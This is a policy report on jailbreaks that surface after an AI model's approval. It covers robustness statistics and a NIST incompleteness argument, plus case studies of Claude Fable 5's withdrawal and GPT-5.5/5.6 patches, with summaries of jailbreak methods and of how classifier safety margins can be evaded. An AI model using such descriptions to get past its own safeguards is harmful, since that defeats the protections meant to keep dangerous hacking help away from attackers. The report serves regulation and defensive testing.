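# Continuing compliance when new jailbreaks appear after an AI model is approved

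## Why a model that passed its test can later fail it

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output they should have blocked, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. Developers look for jailbreaks before they release a model, and a law can make release depend on what they find. But new jailbreaks can appear after a model is approved. Suppose that testers attack a new model in March and succeed less often than the rules allow, so the regulator approves it and it goes on sale in April. In July someone publishes a technique that nobody had tried in March, and it works. The model now exceeds its robustness limit, the stated maximum for how often (or how cheaply) tested attacks may succeed, even though the developer has changed nothing since the test. Lawmakers who set such a limit have to decide in advance what happens when a model exceeds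 it in this way.

### What a robustness test measures

Developers use several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they flag as dangerous. They also control who can open an account, and they monitor use so that they can ban people who keep trying to get dangerous answers. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth, meaning that when one safeguard fails, the others limit the damage.

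The layers help a good deal, but they don't stop every jailbreak. The first classifiers Anthropic built for its Claude models cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for their developers, has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of prohibited requests, while a narrow one works for only a few.

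The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get through. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this rate as an estimate, much as doctors use the survival rate among participants in a clinical trial to draw conclusions about a wider population of patients. They argue that the quantity being estimated has no definite meaning until the testers have fixed what counts as a success, which harmful requests they are sampling from, and what information, resources and method the attacker uses. They are mostly concerned with people who rank one model or attack above another using figures that estimate different things, but the point also applies to a single model at two dates. If attackers in July use different methods from the testers in March, the March figure does not estimate the success rate of the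 July attacks.

An attack's success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or over many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testers can instead measure how much effort a jailbreak takes, which is arguably closer to what a regulator cares about. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart and found that an expert needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak working on the earlier one and over 7 hours on the later one. This kind of result also goes out of date. The 10-minute attack used a vulnerability that was already public, while the 7-hour attack required the expert to invent something new. Once someone publishes the new method, other attackers can use it without spending 7 hours.

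### Three thousand attempts without a success

In an illustrative case, a regulator requires that no more than 0.1% of attacks succeed. Testers make 3,000 independent attempts, and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 attempts this is 0.1%, so the testers can report with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1%, and the regulator approves the model.

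The upper bound applies only to the success rate of attacks drawn from the same pool as the 3,000 test attempts. If a new technique appears that succeeds 40% of the time, the test did not measure its success rate, because none of the 3,000 attempts used it. Testing 30,000 attempts from the old pool would have lowered the upper bound to 0.01%, but the new technique would still work 40% of the time.

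The testers' result was correct and still holds for the old pool of attacks, but attackers have stopped drawing from that pool. A serious attacker would use the new technique every time, but even rare use is enough to break the limit. If one attempt in 400 uses the technique, which works 40% of the time, and every other attempt still fails, the overall success rate is already 0.1% (40% of 1/400).

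Something close to this happened in early 2026. Anthropic reported that its next generation of classifiers had undergone more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (testing by people who play the attacker) and 198,000 attempts, which turned up one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, dates that result to January and AISI's stronger attack method to February. AISI reported that this automated method defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a defence that had withstood over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with only one fully successful attack. These results are not a clean before-and-after comparison of one system, because the 3,700 hours were spent on the older classifiers and the 198,000 attempts on the newer ones. Still, a long and honest test did not reveal the technique that came next.

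The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, like coin tosses. Often they aren't, even in the test. If the 3,000 prompts are minor variations on 30 ideas, the calculation should use a number closer to 30 than to 3,000, and 3/30 is 10%. Real attackers break this assumption more badly because they learn which requests the safeguards block and adjust the next one, which raises their chance of success as they go.

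*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success, using attacks adapted to each one. The success rate rose above 90% for most of them. A near-zero score against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence about how a defence will perform against an attacker who has studied it. These figures don't predict success rates against commercial products, because the study tested each defence alone, while developers combine several. It also gave the attacker ample computing power, since its aim was to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break.

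### Vassilev's argument that no finite set of guardrails is enough

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no amount of testing can exhaust the supply of new jailbreak techniques. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

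Vassilev models the guardrails (his word for safeguards of every type) as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement about a prompt only if it can verify a proof of that statement. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by putting harmless text in front of it. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If the checker could verify that statement for one of them, a short program could search all possible proofs, find such a prompt and print it. For large n, this program would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the verified statement. So there are truths about forbidden prompts that the checker can never verify, and Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

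The argument assumes that the attacker works through prompts and that the system makes every decision by computation. The first version also assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. A second version covers real models, which accept only a finite amount of text at once. In this version, Vassilev relies on there being vastly more possible prompts than rules, and points out that no organisation could ever test every prompt.

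The last step, from unprovable statements to jailbreaks, is the weakest. What the proof delivers is an unverifiable statement about how compactly a program can generate a prompt. That is a different thing from a harmful prompt that slips through, and the prompts in the proof are ones that the policy already blocks. There is also a trivial counterexample: nobody can jailbreak a filter that refuses everything. So the conclusion can only be about systems that still answer people. (This is not much of a restriction in practice. Anthropic counted it as a drawback of its first classifiers that they raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.)

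The conclusion is still plausible. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, which also supports the conclusion and is probably better evidence for a lawmaker to rely on.

Even at full strength, the theorem would establish only that a bypass exists, not that it is easy to find or that its output is dangerous. A bypass that took a government's resources to find and produced only a page from a chemistry textbook would satisfy it. Vassilev accepts that finding a bypass may be difficult, since the proof doesn't show attackers how to do it and leaves developers room to harden their systems. In a June 2026 release, NIST set out the three practices he recommends. Red teams should search constantly for new adversarial prompts so that they find them before attackers do. Developers should keep updating the guardrails against whatever the red teams discover. Operators should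 plan how to limit the impact of a successful exploit and recover quickly. The aim is to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have.

If that is right, every developer would break a rule that no jailbreak may exist. Developers could meet a limit on how often or how easily attacks succeed, but they would have to keep working to stay within it.

### Different reasons for a later failure

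In the July example, the model already had the flaw when it was approved, and the new prompt would have worked that day if anyone had tried it. People learned of the flaw only later, and the developer may have had no realistic way to learn of it sooner.

The developer can introduce other flaws after approval by updating the model, retraining a classifier or offering a new form of access. A more capable version is not necessarily safer. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its robustness (R² = 0.097). Flaws that come from such changes are easier for a regulator to deal with, because the developer knows the date of the change and can test again before releasing it.

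The danger can also grow while the model and the attacks stay the same. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through how a developer might argue that its safeguards keep risk below a threshold, and notes that the parts of a harmful project that do not involve AI may get easier over time. A partial answer that was useless in March could complete a harmful project in July because some other tool now supplies the rest. The attack success rate would be the same on both dates, so a limit stated as a rate would not reflect the increased danger.

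These cases call for different treatment because the developer controls its own updates but not the jailbreaks other people invent or what other tools can do. It can still monitor both.

### What lawmakers would have to settle

Few jurisdictions yet approve models against a numeric jailbreak limit, so the approval in the example is largely hypothetical. The EU's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) leaves out numeric performance indicators and says not to expect them in the final version. The nearest thing to a numeric limit is in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation that took effect in November 2025 and supports the filing and registration of generative AI services. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those drawn.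 Providers must refresh the bank at least once a month and assess the model again after important updates. Refreshing the bank helps keep it current, but the test still uses set questions, so a model could pass comfortably while a new jailbreak was circulating.

Any jurisdiction that goes further will have to decide when to test again. It could set dates in advance or wait for a trigger, such as an update or a newly reported attack. Clymer and colleagues favour testing continuously while the model is available, and describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification".

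It will also have to decide how fast the developer must fix what the tests find. The EU Cyber Resilience Act already sets deadlines for reporting flaws in digital products, but the right deadline for fixing a jailbreak depends on how quickly somebody could do harm with it. Clymer and colleagues assume a deadline of one month, which was enough in their simulation because a universal jailbreak took three months to push risk over the threshold. But they call the figure arbitrary and say it would be too slow if the jailbreak let a user cause large-scale harm within days. A deadline has little effect for open-weight models, which users download and run themselves, because the developer no longer hosts the copies it would need to patch.

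The hardest question is whether the developer has broken the rule. If the rule requires a model to meet the limit only on release, nothing that happens afterward can put the developer in breach. If the model must meet the limit for as long as it is offered, the developer is in breach as soon as an outsider's jailbreak works, perhaps before the developer has heard of it. US officials had no established process for handling such cases in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from public use. CNAS notes that the severity of the reported jailbreak was still in dispute at the time.

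## Claude Fable 5: released, withdrawn and restored within three weeks

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, took it offline on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. In between, the US government learned of a way past the model's safeguards and barred foreign nationals from using the model without a licence. The events resemble the March-to-July example, compressed into a few days, except that no regulator had approved the model. Anthropic and several outside groups had tested it, and officials knew it was coming, but nobody had certified it and no US law set a robustness limit. The government acted under export control law, which governs who may receive a technology.

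### What testers found before the release

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of critical software. It released Fable 5 to the general public, with classifiers meant to prevent people from using those skills. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a conversation). Anything the probe flags goes to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. After a block, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic reported in its launch post that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

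Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to be perfect. It expected them to hold up for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and it promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. For the tests it wrote a set of realistic hacking tasks that its older models could usually complete. If a tester then failed to get a task done, the likely reason was the safeguards and not a lack of skill in the model. The main results were these:

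| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of the tasks, mostly simple ones |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing firm | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five more on another method | Exploited a Firefox flaw and did some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
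| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, partly extended to longer tasks |

The 100,000 attempts are less reassuring than they look because the participants were attacking a different model with a similar classifier. They also could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface, and could not rewind a conversation after a block, which real attackers can do. Anthropic itself lists these caveats.

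AISI attacked the safeguards that Anthropic launched, and it got further. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, such as how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, where the model carries out a series of actions with software tools, and the model sometimes completed several malicious steps. They could not reliably get it to finish a long task, and they were still modifying the attack when Fable 5 was released. AISI described these results as interim and warned against using the time they took to judge the safeguards' relative strength.

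Another outside partner had tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests. The difference between this result and what AISI achieved in a few hours fits what Nasr and colleagues found about fixed lists of attacks.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, stated that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the model. AISI's finding may contradict this, depending on the definition. The system card uses the term only for jailbreaks that unblock most or all hacking tasks at once, which AISI had not shown. If it is enough for one technique to work across a wide range of prohibited requests, AISI may already have had a universal jailbreak for single questions before the release.

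The launch post limited the claim to "long-form agentic tasks" and added that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's later statements, on 12 and 30 June, left out both details. They aren't false on the strict definition, but someone who read only those statements would think the safeguards had done better than they had. A law that treated universal jailbreaks differently from narrow ones would need a single definition of "universal" that specifies whether it covers single answers, long tasks or both.

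### A voluntary framework that nobody had written yet

On 2 June, a week before the release, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

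The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme, and there was no finished process for Fable 5 to go through on 9 June.

It is less clear what officials and Anthropic had agreed informally. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that the release would be the first test case for the order. Both accounts can be true, but neither describes anyone approving the model. Silence from officials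 is a poor substitute for approval because it doesn't record which tests they relied on or what would change their minds.

The order has no procedure for a jailbreak discovered after release. It does create a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The order gave the Treasury, working with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, 30 days to set up a body that coordinates the search for software flaws, checks the findings, and helps decide which patches should go out first. Companies take part voluntarily. If a jailbreak led Fable 5 to find a flaw in a bank's software, the clearinghouse could help get the software fixed, but the jailbreak itself would be outside its remit. The White House had launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle by mid-July, as Moussouris, a security specialist involved in the dispute described below, noted on her company's blog.

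### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. (Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.) At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

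The letter required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement extended to "deemed exports", the legal term for releasing controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone's access.

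The government restricted the models under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as a letter to Lutnick from Rep. Liccardo's office notes (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). CNAS describes the decision as the government's first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. Other agencies did not formally review the decision beforehand. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

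The government put a licence requirement on Fable 5, and Anthropic shut the model down because it couldn't comply any other way. The government never found that the model had failed a test or that Anthropic had broken a safety rule. The order also covered Mythos 5, which has no comparable hacking safeguards for a jailbreak to defeat. That is hard to explain if the jailbreak was the only concern. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a second motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

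### What the bypass obtained

Public accounts of Amazon's report come mostly from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had shown her the report and asked for her opinion. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

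In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers gave several models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review. The researchers then got around the refusal with the kind of requests defenders make every day, and used several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test whether a fix works. In her view this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes.

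Anthropic calls it a minor bypass. The company says the method led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. Anthropic concludes from this that the technique gave nobody access to the capabilities that set Mythos apart.

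This is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. If the problems were easy enough for Haiku 4.5, they could not have shown what Fable 5 would do with harder ones. Settling this would require applying the same technique to flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and seeing whether Fable 5 found them too. Perhaps Anthropic or the government did this in the two weeks that followed, but neither has published such a result. The people who made the comparison and the expert who publicly backed it had either a stake in the outcome or an invitation from Anthropic.

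Administration officials described a far more serious bypass, telling Fox Business that Amazon and the other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argued that a bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. The administration has not published evidence that the bypass went that far. The public evidence better supports Anthropic's description of the outputs, but it does not show how far a determined attacker could have pushed the method.

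### How a jailbreak can succeed without reaching anything dangerous

Anthropic's defence of the safeguards rests on what it calls a safety margin. It deliberately sets the classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, which blocks many that are probably harmless. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a classifier scores the danger of each request from 0 to 100, and that truly harmful requests start at 70. A developer without a safety margin would block everything from 70 up. If a jailbreak disguises requests so that each one scores 25 points too low, a request that deserves a 90 scores 65 and gets an answer. A developer with a safety margin might block everything from 40 up. The jailbreak would still work on a request that deserves a 60, which would score 35, but that request isn't truly harmful, and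 the classifier would block the one that scores 65. However, the classifier would also refuse legitimate users' harmless requests that score between 40 and 69.

The margin helps only against weak jailbreaks. A disguise worth 60 points would get the 90 through in either case, and a universal jailbreak is roughly a disguise that works for everything. Anthropic said on 30 June that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then had stayed within the margin or in the ambiguous zone just beyond it.

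If a robustness limit counts every request that gets past a classifier, a developer with a wide margin may record more successful attacks than one with no margin, because it tries to block more requests. It could then improve its score by narrowing its margin, which would weaken its protection. A limit that counts only harmful outputs avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which outputs are harmful.

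In July, Anthropic published a scheme that sorts hacking-related requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It treats vulnerability-finding as low-risk if other widely available models or tools can do it, and as high-risk otherwise. An output can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk because a competitor has released a better model, even if Fable 5 itself hasn't changed.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits the low-risk category. The one demonstration of an exploit is harder to classify that way, because the July post lists exploit development as a high-risk use and makes no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. Anthropic had described the whole episode as routine defensive work, and Moussouris's account of scripts for testing repairs supports that description. Someone applying Anthropic's categories strictly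 could still count the exploit demonstration as a real failure of the safeguards.

### Close the hole now, or keep the model running

According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei declined, and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the control. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave it no details, only a demand to take the model down within 90 minutes.

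The two accounts conflict on whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the flaw. Ninety minutes is enough time to switch a model off, but probably not enough to identify a flaw that nobody has described to the developer, train a new classifier against it, and check that the classifier works.

The officials' basic argument is sound. When a trusted company reports a flaw in the safeguards of a model with unusual hacking skills, the government can't immediately know how serious the flaw is. If it waits for a full assessment and the worst case is true, attackers will have had access to the model in the meantime. A short pause causes users some inconvenience. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concludes that there was no jailbreak but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when asked, because the government needs to be able to demand this in an emergency and deserves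 some deference when it says there is one.

Anthropic replied that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at every leading developer if it applied this standard to everyone. No developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so each new model could be recalled soon after release.

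The argument works against a rule that any jailbreak means withdrawal, but less well against the choice Sacks describes, which is to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model until it is fixed. How disruptive that would be depends on how often people find jailbreaks and how long the fixes take. Fable 5 was offline for about two and a half weeks. If researchers found one such jailbreak every month and each took two weeks to fix, the model would be unavailable about half the time. If each fix took a day, it would be unavailable about 3% of the time, which most users could tolerate. The public record doesn't show how much of the two and a half weeks was spent building the new classifier and how much was spent negotiating, so that period is only an upper bound on how long the fix took.

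The administration also did not mean to apply the standard to everyone. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a bypass matters because of what the underlying model could do for an attacker, so the same bypass in a weaker model would require no action. Anthropic instead judged the bypass by what it had produced. This difference explains much of the dispute, including why officials weren't satisfied by Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, which the company considered decisive. Anthropic's warning about the whole industry is also less persuasive if the standard exempts weaker models, at least until other developers reach the same level.

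Dozens of specialists sided with Anthropic on the outcome, signing an open letter that called for an end to the controls, CyberScoop reports, although Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's paper. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Sacks denied any connection. A procedure written in advance, with a named authority and a stated threshold, would have made such suspicions easier to test.

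### The new classifier and its price

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

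By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects that the model's answers in the remaining cases would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic has given no figure for other techniques, or for versions of this one adapted to evade the new classifier.

Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary and includes no numbers, so it gives little evidence of how much the patch improved the safeguards. But it suggests that the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards in place when their secretary ordered the restrictions.

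The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and users who trigger it get their answer from Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the behaviour, at least in the form Amazon reported, but its own account of the false alarms supports her second prediction. After Fable 5 came back, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hold defenders back while adversaries carry on.

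The gain in security is less clear. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 takes over, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. If the company's comparison is right, the patch moved those particular tasks from one model that could do them to another. The patch would be more useful if the technique also worked on harder targets, which the published evidence doesn't rule out. Anthropic's argument that the bypass was trivial therefore weakens the case that users gained much in return for the extra refusals. They did get the model back, which may have been the main purpose of the patch.

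### What Anthropic promised

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

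According to Anthropic's own, more detailed list, the company will give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and will assign technical staff to help with the testing. When somebody finds a significant jailbreak, Anthropic will investigate quickly, notify the relevant officials, and give them the new safeguards to test independently. It will also take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

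The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and started setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe class of jailbreak, it has committed to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

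The undertakings set no robustness limit or patch deadline. They give no figure for "quickly", and the promise about the most severe jailbreaks covers when work must start but not when it must finish. They also name no penalty, so their force comes from Lutnick's power to reimpose the licence. He may do so if "circumstances change", which leaves him wide discretion. Soon after the original letter of 12 June, one person familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". The letter didn't contradict the executive order, which says only that its own section on frontier models creates no licensing power, and export control law already contained one.

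Anthropic says it supports giving government the power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. It has also called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. The June episode sets no precedent for whether a later jailbreak would put a developer in breach of such a statute, because there was no rule in force that Anthropic could have breached.

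### The safeguards kept changing

On 11 June, two days after the release and before the shutdown, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards so that Opus 4.8 would answer requests about building advanced AI systems. It added the new hacking classifier at the end of the month. On 7 August it relaxed the biology safeguards, which had been sending many everyday health and education questions to the weaker model. The update cut biology-related switches to that model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

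That makes three changes in about two months, some tightening the safeguards and some loosening them. The system card warns that classifier settings change on a different schedule from the models, and that its results for Fable 5 describe the product as it stood in early June. A certificate issued on 9 June would have had the same limitation. If the law required a new test only when a developer released a new model, none of the three changes would have required one. If it required a full test after every change, Anthropic might have hesitated to ship an urgent patch or the August update, which spared people needless refusals when they asked about their lab results. The law could instead require retesting only the area that a change affects, with a faster track for patches.

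Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.1. In its system card, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on the new scale. This statement is narrower than the June one about universal jailbreaks and does not rule out jailbreaks of lower severity.

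## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: what fixing a reported jailbreak achieves

A deadline for fixing jailbreaks is useful only if the fixes work and someone other than the developer can confirm it. Anthropic's success figure for its new Fable 5 classifier covers only the technique Amazon reported. OpenAI published more about its fixes when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 that summer. Both times, AISI broke the safeguards before the release and OpenAI patched them, but when each model went on sale, outsiders still knew little about how well the patches worked.

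### A fix that AISI could not check

Before GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The jailbreak also worked in multi-turn agentic tasks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration issue. AISI gave the same account in its own evaluation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

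The fix may have worked perfectly. OpenAI could have rerun the jailbreak itself, but it does not report doing so. It does report that the launch version blocked "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks" from its external red-teaming campaigns. It describes those campaigns separately from AISI's test, so this result may not cover the six-hour jailbreak.

A configuration issue could decide whether a developer meets a patch deadline. Suppose a law had given OpenAI 14 days. OpenAI would have complied as soon as it shipped the update if the regulator accepted its word that it had updated the safeguards. But if the regulator required an outside tester to confirm the fix, OpenAI could have missed the deadline even though the fix worked, because it had sent the tester the wrong version.

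### GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 companies first

In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved these companies, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were taking part. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that the White House cleared a wider release after technical testing and talks with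 OpenAI's executives. The model went on general release on 9 July.

A limited release gives the developer time to fix jailbreaks while only a few known customers can use the model. It also gave OpenAI time to report more of its testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak results for the full set of safeguards only from an automated search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 13 days later, adds results from four private red-teaming organisations and AISI, which considerably change the overall findings.

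The automated search used over 700,000 hours of graphics chip time, roughly a month's use of 1,000 chips. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can each take hundreds of actions. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version of the model, completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking switched on, the model completed 10.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the rate for this attack fell to 0%.

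The four private organisations started on 3 June and worked for more than a month. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the AI system that decides whether to block an answer, and showed them the classifiers' verdicts in real time. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all of their findings before launch, but it does not say how many there were or describe them.

AISI had similar access and could also read the exact policy wording that the safeguards enforce. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. Some of them enabled long agentic tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they did not appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI writes that it "worked to reproduce and mitigate" these jailbreaks, a weaker claim than it makes about the private teams' findings. AISI expects further testing to find similar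 jailbreaks.

Real attackers can't see the classifiers' verdicts or the policy, so they would probably need longer than AISI did. Even so, the best automated attack from a month of computing on the equivalent of 1,000 chips succeeded on only a tenth of the tasks, while a few people with good access found jailbreaks for long tasks in hours. Reducing the automated attack's success rate to 0% was therefore poor evidence about what skilled people would find next.

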